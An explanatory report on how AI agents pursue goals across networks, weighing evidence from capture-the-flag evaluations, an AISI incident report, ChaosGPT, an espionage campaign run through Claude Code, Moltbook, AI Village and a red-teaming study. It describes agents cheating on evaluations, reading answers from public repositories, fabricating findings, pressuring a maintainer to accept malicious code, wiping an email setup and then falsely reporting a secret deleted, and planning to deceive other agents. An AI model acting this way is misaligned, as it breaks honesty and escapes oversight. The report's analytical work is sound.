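# AI agents pursuing goals across computer networks: what the evidence shows and does not show

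## Agents, test environments and the claims a demonstration can support

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can work for hours on a goal such as "fix this program" or "raise money for charity", running commands on a computer and reading the output without a person typing anything. Developers began building such systems in earnest in 2023, mostly as experiments. By 2026 people used them every day, mainly to write software.

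The same arrangement lets an agent act on computers that nobody meant it to touch. By 2026, agents had copied themselves across test networks, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Reports of such events often conflate the claims that agents can do this, that they are prone to do it, and that they meant to do it. Distinguishing these claims takes some knowledge of how agents work and how people test them.

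### How a language model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having no memory across calls and no ability to act. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model a text called the prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

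Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software. The harness puts a good deal of other text before that request in the prompt: general instructions, a list of tools, a note on file permissions and network access, and the name of the current folder. The model then produces a short piece of reasoning and a tool call, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt. The prompt now contains the request, the model's earlier step and the file, so the model can write the diagram with its next tool call. When it has no more tool calls to make, it writes a closing message and control returns to the user. In Bolin's example, the user complains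 that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history in the prompt.

The text grew during all of this, but the model did not change. An agent's memory is mostly text that the harness keeps and feeds back to the model. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so on a long job Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. This can lose details, including, in principle, a limit that the user set at the start.

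The effects of small design choices in a harness can be mistaken for traits of the agent. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, provides an example. Whenever a model's output contained no tool call, the harness inserted a message telling it to go on to the next step. Someone who watched only the actions might credit the model with persistence that came partly from these automatic messages.

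A harness can also run several copies of a model at once. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planner hands subtasks to separate executor agents. Copies share nothing unless the harness passes text between them or they find their own way to communicate. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July 2026, describes an agent that left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Other agents working on the same challenge found and used them.

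### What an agent can reach

The most consequential tool is usually the command line, because it lets the agent do anything the machine's user account can do. The agent can use credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other machines, which people often leave in ordinary files. It can also download ready-made code from public stores called package repositories. Web access and email let it read text from strangers and write back to them. People set up these connections for ordinary purposes, but the agent can use them for others. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that some agents in a programming test used a package manager to install a newer version of the code they were supposed to repair.

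A sandbox is a computer environment meant to cut the agent off from other systems and the internet. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) divides isolation into three separate settings: which tools the model may call, whether its commands can break out onto the host machine, and what they can reach over the network. A test can be strict on one and lax on another. In AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox and the harness sends its commands in. So when people say that such an agent "escaped", they mean that its commands took effect somewhere they should not have, not that the model itself moved.

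A sandbox also may not cover every tool an agent can use. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in command-line tool, so any tools the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

Much of the evidence on agents and break-ins comes from capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists have long used for training and competition. The agent must break into a target and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) give the agent a virtual machine with attack tools and connect it over a private network to a second, vulnerable machine. The prompt describes the agent as a specialist on an authorised penetration test, gives the target's address and explains what a flag looks like. Between runs, the software restores both machines to a clean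 state so that nothing left from one attempt can help the next. A task normally also has a scope, which defines the systems and methods the agent may use.

Scoring can be as crude as checking whether the agent returned the correct string. In its transcript study, AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 tasks and capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words). It reported the share of tasks that each model solved at least once. Al-Kaswan and colleagues give partial credit for milestones, such as recovering a password.

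A correct flag does not show how the agent got it. Milner and colleagues took 1,056 flags that six models had recovered and reconstructed how the agent got each one. For 72.9% of them, the agent had carried out an attack. For another 10.9%, it had worked the flag out in its reasoning, and a human reviewer accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the flag was openly accessible. One agent could not reach its target, so it read the answer in the organisers' public code repository.

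Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. Hamin and Edelman distinguish looking up the answer from fooling the grading software. In one of their tests, the agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but in at least 4.8% of the logs it scored by crashing the server instead. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested attempted to cheat. AISI uses the word "cheating" "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", which seems right because the set-up sometimes comes close to encouraging the shortcut. For example, one prompt in *CTFusion* (2026), a capture-the-flag benchmark, tells the agent to begin with a web search.

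Evaluators find out what happened in a run by reading its transcript, which records the agent's actions, their results and usually its written reasoning. The record of actions and results is more reliable than the reasoning, or chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts and which may not reflect what drives the action. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the step that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether the step would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

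### Why a result belongs to model and harness together

An agent's score can depend on its harness as well as its model, though headlines credit the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a harness made by its developer, Anthropic. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models in two harnesses on scientific work and found that neither harness was consistently better.

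Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suspect that many of the performance gaps between harnesses are noise. They ran seven models through three widely used harnesses, then reran the same combinations. On the hardest programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did simply rerunning the same combination. Some differences were real, though. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 points with another. Agents' results often vary between identical runs. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of their configurations five times, and 42% of the configurations finished the job in some runs but not in others.

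Liu and Han's design is better because most of the earlier comparisons lack a rerun to compare the gap with. But Liu and Han measured whether the agent completes a job, not whether it follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking policy. One model ranked first of four in a harness with a reviewing step (93.6% of cases correct) and last in a harness where it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The sample was small, and the evidence that harnesses affect different models differently is only suggestive.

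The harness also determines what the agent can access. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs, which allowed web access, because the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Closing the network removed that route. A figure for how often a model takes shortcuts means little unless readers know which shortcuts were available.

### Four claims that reports run together

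Take an invented case. A firm asks an agent to repair a program that produces the weekly sales report. The program fails because it cannot read a database. Somebody has left a file on the same machine with the database administrator's password in it. The agent opens the file, logs in with the password and gets the report working. An account of this could be making any of four claims:

1. The agent can find and use a password when told to.
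2. It did so on one occasion, unasked.
3. It tends to do so when a job is stuck and a password lies within reach.
4. It did so in order to bring something about.

A capability demonstration shows that an agent can do something when told to. For example, a tester tells the agent to find a password and log in, then checks in the transcript that it got in that way. One clean success under stated conditions is enough. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the agent may not have tried. In the transcript study, AISI found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, so AISI could not say whether the model could have solved those tasks.

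Showing that the agent did so *unasked* requires the full record of one run, including everything the harness put in the prompt. If the prompt said "use any means available", the agent was not acting unasked. The database's own log should confirm the login, since an agent's account of its actions can be wrong. The firm never mentioned passwords, so reasonable people will disagree about whether the agent overstepped by using one. None of this evidence shows how often agents behave this way.

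A claim about what the agent *tends* to do, its propensity, requires many runs, a stated class of situations and a count of the runs in which the behaviour did not occur. The agent's capabilities do not reveal its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently because their propensities differed. *PropensityBench* (2025) separates the two by offering the agent a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which can complete the task, so the lack of an alternative cannot explain a harmful choice. For the sales report, the tester would add a form that grants proper database access within a minute. If the password were the only way in, a high rate of using it might show only that the agent finishes its tasks.

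A small number of runs can easily miss rare behavior. If the agent takes the password in 2% of runs, the chance that it never does so in ten runs is about 82% (0.98^10). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives the kind of figure needed, a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but that rate applies to AISI's tasks and tools.

The last claim is about intent, which means doing something because of what one expects it to bring about. A tester can look for evidence of intent by changing what the agent has reason to expect. In a method called resampling, the tester restarts the model from just before the login, with the transcript edited so that the report already works. If the agent now leaves the password alone, that supports the view that it logged in to repair the report. If it logs in anyway, there is another explanation,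 perhaps a habit picked up from training text in which programs routinely read password files, or an interest in the access itself. Further edits would have to separate these explanations. The tester can use a line in the chain of thought, such as "I need this to fix the report", to decide what to try first. Theories differ on how much intent requires beyond acting on expected results.

Showing that an agent tends to do something does not establish that it acts on purpose, or the reverse, since a tendency can exist without a purpose and an agent can do something on purpose only once.

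### Experiments, deployments and accidents

In a designed experiment, researchers choose the task, the tools and the starting state, and they can rerun it with one thing changed. Claims about an agent's tendencies and purposes depend heavily on this control. However, researchers cannot control how the agent interprets its situation. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026), an agent in a sandbox worked out that it was being evaluated and named the institute. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and AISI warns that removing the clues may not help, because an empty environment is also a clue.

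A public deployment puts the agent on production systems that real users depend on. The environment is real, but almost nothing in it is controlled. People intervene, developers change the harness partway through, and nobody can rerun the same week without a particular email to test whether it triggered what the agent did. The public also tends to hear about the runs that someone thought worth reporting. A deployment can show convincingly that an agent did something unasked, but it rarely shows how often this happens unless the operator also publishes the uneventful runs.

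Accidental incidents also have real targets, and nobody staged them. The test in AISI's July 2026 report began as a designed experiment and became an accidental incident. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately leaving the internet open and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. It did this through the open network, without breaking out of its sandbox.

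That is good evidence that agents did these things unasked, but ten in 122 is a poor estimate of how often they do them. Of the 19 separate actions AISI counted, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most were part of a single sustained effort. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope of the task, although it acted the same way in some runs with sound instructions. AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and says it cannot yet tell how likely it is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. Answering those questions would require another designed experiment, with a corrected prompt and no access to the real internet.

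## Autonomy: how much of the work the agent did without people

In the invented case of the sales report, nobody told the agent to use the administrator's password, so a headline saying that it "autonomously" logged in would be accurate. But the firm did give it the job, and a reader of that headline could easily think the agent had decided by itself to go after a database. To see how much an agent did without people, it helps to ask who made each of five decisions:

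1. Who chose the goal?
2. Who chose the target, meaning the system, organisation or person the agent acted on?
3. Who chose the means, meaning the steps and the tools?
4. Who corrected errors?
5. Who decided when to stop?

An agent is autonomous in one of these decisions if it made the decision itself and no person had to approve it. A decision that a person wrote into the harness in advance counts as that person's.

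Almost every agent chooses some of its own steps, because people use agents to avoid specifying each one. The percentage of steps an agent performs is therefore a misleading measure of its autonomy. If a user types one sentence and the agent then runs 999 commands, the agent has performed 99.9% of the steps but had no say in the goal. In experiments that leave agents alone for weeks with a benign goal, the agents also do much of the correcting that people would otherwise do. In break-ins that nobody ordered, such as the one at Hugging Face, the agent also chose the target.

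### ChaosGPT

The developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. It was one of the first widely available programs to run a language model in a loop. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program breaks the goals into smaller tasks and works through them. People used it for market research, podcast outlines and recipes, and within a week of its release somebody had used it to make ChaosGPT.

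ChaosGPT's user set its goals, which included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). The user also assigned it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The user chose "continuous mode", in which the program keeps running until it has met its goals. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that the program warned the user to continue "at your own risk", and the user typed "y".

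ChaosGPT then wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available and searched Google for them. It found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It started a second agent to do more research on weapons. When the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and tell it to ignore its programming. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. According to Vice, its total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

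The malicious goal came from ChaosGPT's user, who typed it in before the agent started. Someone else gave the same program a goal about recipes, and it collected recipes. ChaosGPT chose its own means, and nobody specifically told it to deceive another agent. But the user had asked for a manipulative character, so the deception was close to following instructions.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* treated ChaosGPT as an example of the risk from individual bad actors, which seems right. It also said the agent lacked the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. That was true of an agent running GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show what a current model could do for a user with the same goal.

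### The Alignment Research Center's evaluation

The evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested agents more carefully that same year (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). The team wanted to know how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install themselves on new machines and change their approach when a plan fails. It built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same twelve tasks, all easier than surviving outside a test environment.

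The agents completed their task in 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed it in another 3. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a number on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read stories. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

The agents made serious mistakes on the hardest tasks. The researchers asked one agent to get a Harvard student's login details with a fake email (the student had consented). It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. Another agent had to make sure its own harness would restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it ran a command that would have shut the harness down if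 the harness had been on the same machine.

People made more of the decisions than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose the tasks and also wrote broader goals into the prompts. They told the three GPT-4 agents that their ultimate goal was to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible", and they told the Claude agent to survive for as long as possible. An agent that plans to acquire money or servers in these transcripts is therefore following its prompt.

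The overseers also overrode refusals. When a model wrote "I cannot complete this task", they replaced the sentence with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. They did this ten times in the fake-email run, for only about 6% of the agent's actions, but each time a person decided that the agent would go on after it had declined. Kinniment and colleagues disclosed this and had a good reason for it, since they were testing what the agent could do and not what it was inclined to do. But it would be wrong to cite the run as a case of an AI choosing to steal a password.

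These results are now out of date. The team became METR, an independent organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can handle. By January 2026, its test suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR wrote that relatively few of the tasks were still beyond the latest models (METR, 2026).

METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in about half its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a person. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The horizon was about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. In 2023 the agents got stuck on sign-up pages, but by 2026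 METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. Agents have since copied themselves across test networks. Still, a time horizon measures how long an agent can choose its methods and correct errors without help while pursuing a goal that somebody else set.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

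The operators chose a target. Claude scanned its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported what it had found. An operator then approved the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and worked out what each one opened, but an operator had to authorise using them to move deeper into the network. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and an operator made the final decision about what to take. Anthropic estimates in its shorter summary that operators made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign.

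Headlines reported that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the full report, this is a share of the *tactical* work, which Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, without counting decisions. The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples was between 86% and 99%. Yet the operators chose the goal and the targets, and they could veto each escalation. Anthropic's phrase "largely executed without human intervention at scale" is fair if it refers only to carrying out the work.

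The operators also hid the goal from Claude by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. A program they had written tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Anthropic calls Claude the orchestrator in one passage and an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system in another. Ordinary software may therefore have done some of the work that no person did by hand, and the 80 to 90% figure does not separate that work from Claude's.

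Claude made mistakes that people had to correct. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as a discovery. These errors also make the approvals weaker evidence of human control. An operator who spends ten minutes reading Claude's report on four hours of work can refuse approval, but bases that decision on what Claude wrote.

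Many security specialists were unimpressed. Reports of this kind normally list indicators of compromise, such as web domains and file fingerprints, so other organisations can search their networks for the same attackers. Anthropic published none and did not name the attack tools. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a specialist known as djnn complaining that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence, a claim about motive that has little bearing on who did the hacking. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of attack techniques, has since added an entry on the campaign, but the entry relies on Anthropic's report and so does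 not independently confirm it.

The complaint is justified, but indicators of compromise would mainly have helped to confirm that the break-ins happened. Outsiders would need the operators' prompts and approvals to check the claim about autonomy, and Anthropic left those out. Anthropic itself could see only the operators' use of Claude. Its logs would not include any time they spent planning, writing their software or checking results elsewhere, so its estimate that humans did 10 to 20% of the work may be too low.

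Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes academics who disagreed about how much was new. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and called the operation "a hybrid model". Anthropic's own list of approval points roughly fits that description. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, considered the attacks trivial and thought the new part was how far the AI had coordinated them.

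Later data give Wilkes some support. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the group used about as many techniques as many medium-risk attackers, but stood out for how the model chained the steps together. This was unusual. Of the 832 accounts in the study, all banned by Anthropic for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about two thirds used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had broken into.

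Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes indicators of compromise, reports that by September 2026 the approach had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but some had handed more of the error correction to agents. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until they no longer did.

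### Moltbook

The dispute over the espionage campaign is about how much the agent decided, but on Moltbook it is often unclear whether an agent wrote the text at all. Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only meant to read. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that regularly prompts an agent to check the site and decide whether to post. Within days of the launch, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans, inventing a secret language and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

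At that point the site could not check whether a poster was an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects what investigators soon found. The security company Wiz discovered that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media reported that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. In February the site added a puzzle to keep humans out, but a person could get past it with a script that sent the puzzle to a language model.

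Li then tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at the timing of posts. An agent that posts only when its harness wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, and prompts from a person will make those intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give a score above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human involvement.

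Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted on each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The themes of consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency all started with accounts that posted irregularly. Agents' references to "my human" came from suggestions in the site's instructions.

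The evidence is weaker for the posts that alarmed people most. The account that started the anti-human manifestos scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Li attributes the manifestos to people mainly because anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login. Li infers that this content had depended on people to keep it going. That is plausible, but all six themes declined after the restart, so this one may also have lost its novelty.

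The timing measure also has problems. An owner can write an agent's opinions into its configuration and let it post them on schedule, and an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. Li found no significant link between timing and either the content of the posts or the characteristics of the owners' accounts, so the case for the measure depends heavily on the shutdown. But Li's explanations of what happened after the restart contradict each other, although the counts behind them could both be right. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours, and Li says this was because the regular agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again. The share of regular accounts then rose to 47.9% over the first few days, which Li attributes to these agents needing no manual help.

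*Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a message that asked agents to repost it and to save the request in their memory. Seven closely synchronized accounts, probably under one person's control, produced most of the traffic, although the message had appeared to be spreading from agent to agent by itself. A few other agents did follow the instruction, but there was no sign that anyone picked it up from them, and the reposting stopped when the seven accounts stopped.

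*When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and topics of discussion, although some give it a lot of freedom. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gathered data on 175,036 agents and could not tell which were autonomous, which were directed by people, and which were actually people. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public posts alone cannot show how far the agents made their own decisions.

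So the alarming posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, but nobody has shown that people wrote most of them. The owner's configuration, the site's suggestions, a direct instruction and the model's own tendencies could all have influenced a typical post, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

The table shows who made each decision in the four cases.

| Decision | ChaosGPT (2023) | Alignment Research Center's evaluation (2023) | Espionage campaign (2025) | Alarming posts on Moltbook (2026) |
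|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user | The researchers | The operators, who hid it from the model | The owner in part, through the configuration; unknown for most single posts |
| Target | The user named humanity; the agent chose to address Twitter users | The researchers | The operators chose the organisations; Claude found the valuable systems inside them | Mostly no specific target |
| Means | The agent | The agent, with overseers overriding refusals and simulating risky actions | Mostly Claude, with human approval before each escalation | The agent, or a person posting through its account |
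| Correcting errors | The agent, with little success | Mostly the agent, with little success; overseers handled faulty tools | The operators, who had to check Claude's claims | Unknown |
| Stopping | Presumably the user, since the program was set to keep running | The agent when it thought it had finished, or preset conditions when it was stuck | The operators decided how much data to take; Anthropic banned the accounts | Owners could disconnect their agents; the January shutdown interrupted all of them |

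## Goal pursuit: what agents do with open-ended objectives over days and weeks

In nearly all of the cases above, a person gave the agent a goal to pursue. It is easy to tell whether an agent has completed a short task. An open-ended objective such as "raise money for charity" has no set steps and no defined end, and an agent can look busy for weeks without making progress.

### What counts as pursuing a goal

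Language models are good at producing a plausible next action. If you tell one to raise money, it will open a donation page, draft a post and start a spreadsheet of donors, since that is what fundraisers do. For the first few hours, an agent that is pursuing the goal looks much like one that is imitating people who do. The difference shows up later, in whether the agent:

- keeps the goal, so that on the eighth day it is still trying to raise money and hasn't moved on to perfecting the spreadsheet;
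- recovers from setbacks, for example by finding another donation site when the first one rejects its account;
- chooses steps because they serve the goal, which includes dropping steps that don't work.

An agent's choice of steps is the hardest part of goal pursuit to judge. An agent that posts every day to an account nobody follows is persistent. Switching to email after learning that its posts bring in nothing would be better evidence that it chooses steps to suit its goal. Even that would not settle whether the agent wants anything.

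The agents that the Alignment Research Center tested in 2023 did badly by this standard. Kinniment and colleagues found that they often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties. In the fake-email run, the agent's steps resembled parts of an attack, but it never carried out a complete one and did not even use the email address that the researchers had left on the server.

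The harness can help an agent keep its goal. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, the prompt at the start of each session includes the current goal, recent chat messages and the agent's memory file. Because of this reminder, sticking to a goal across sessions is weaker evidence that an agent can remember it unaided, and dropping the goal is harder to explain as forgetting.

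### Real goals in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, launched AI Village in April 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. By August 2026 it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and all of them share a group chat. The staff assign a new goal every few weeks. According to AI Village's review of 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December.

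In the early months, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, most of it through Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also wrote an interactive story and got 23 people to come to Dolores Park in San Francisco for a performance. Later they sold about $200 of their own merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week.

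Viewers contributed heavily to the early results. During the fundraiser and the park event, they could write in the agents' chat and help when the agents got stuck. They were also the main source of donations, according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), so the $2,000 reflects the project's audience as well as its agents. The staff closed the chat to humans partway through the merchandise competition. The review calls the later achievements "almost fully autonomous", which seems fair for the daily work, though viewers were still often the customers.

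The experiment with 39 participants shows how an agent can meet a numerical target without achieving its goal. The agents didn't include a control condition, so they had no comparison group for their results. Staff also had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

In 2026 the staff repeated the fundraiser with newer models and a similar number of hours. The agents raised only $510, although they produced more, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. AI Village attributes the lower total mainly to the audience, because fewer people were following along, humans could no longer write in the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

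That's plausible, but the agents also made some poor choices. After a week of interacting with agents outside the Village, they directed most of their fundraising at other AIs, which are unlikely to give to charity. Claude Opus joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote 187,270 of the platform's 187,460 comments. It was persistent, but there is little sign that it chose its steps because they raised money.

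### How agents lose track

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It blamed the software and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help".

Part of the trouble was that Gemini had recorded the earlier errors in its memory as software bugs, so it expected the next failed click to be another bug. Kozobarich explains that such a mistake is hard to undo because of how Village agents manage their memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. The summaries tend to keep conclusions but omit the doubts and reasoning behind them. The agents write handoff notes and lists of lessons learned to make up for this, but they rarely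 reread them.

During the 2026 fundraiser, for example, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on social media for AIs were repeating themselves, so it noted which threads to avoid. This was sensible and served the goal. When the agent later compressed its memory, the note became a long list of threads forbidden in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The agent kept following the rule after it had lost the original reason for it.

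Other agents followed the wording of a goal but missed its purpose. When the staff asked for empty inboxes, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. In a chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves.

### Agents that waited for instructions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had much of what they would need to pursue goals for weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the harness that most Moltbook agents use. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files that lasted between sessions and unrestricted use of the command line. They talked to people and to one another on Discord, a group chat service. For two weeks in January and February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

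OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes and lets it schedule tasks, so an agent could keep a to-do list and work through it unattended. The agents almost never did this. People started most of the actions in the study, and the agents asked their owners for detailed instructions even when an owner had told them to act on their own. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain some of this, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after fixing them.

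Its best-known failure also began with a request. A researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When pressed to find another way, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this more than once, and Ash wiped its own email set-up. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox. Ash acted at a person's repeated urging, which any account of the incident as an AI destroying its owner's email to protect a secret should include.

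The researchers provoked several other failures:

- One agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then handed over the full text of the email that contained it.
- A researcher changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private chat, and the agent deleted its memory and configuration files on his orders.
- Ash adopted a "constitution" stored in an online document that a researcher could edit. When the researcher added a "security test day", Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down.

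In these cases, the agents failed to work out whose instructions they should follow, and the set-up made this harder to judge. Shapira (2026) writes on the study's website that the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked".

The agents did less without prompting. Ash published a document that named six researchers without their consent. Shapira and colleagues call this autonomous, although they also mention that Ash's owner had asked it to post a summary of its previous day. In a more encouraging case, an owner reminded two agents to check their email, and both posted summaries of what they had been doing. One noticed that the same researcher had asked both to move files, and warned the other that this looked like manipulation. They agreed to be more careful.

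In another episode, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and a worried owner shut one of them down. A person had in fact been prodding them every few messages. The researchers then set up such a loop on purpose by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's posts. The two agents kept going for at least nine days and, without being asked, designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. They used about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than the 2.5 million AISI allowed for a single attempt at a capture-the-flag task.

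Many of the attacks failed. The agents refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails, or obey commands hidden in images or disguised as system messages. Two agents also rejected an email from someone claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over.

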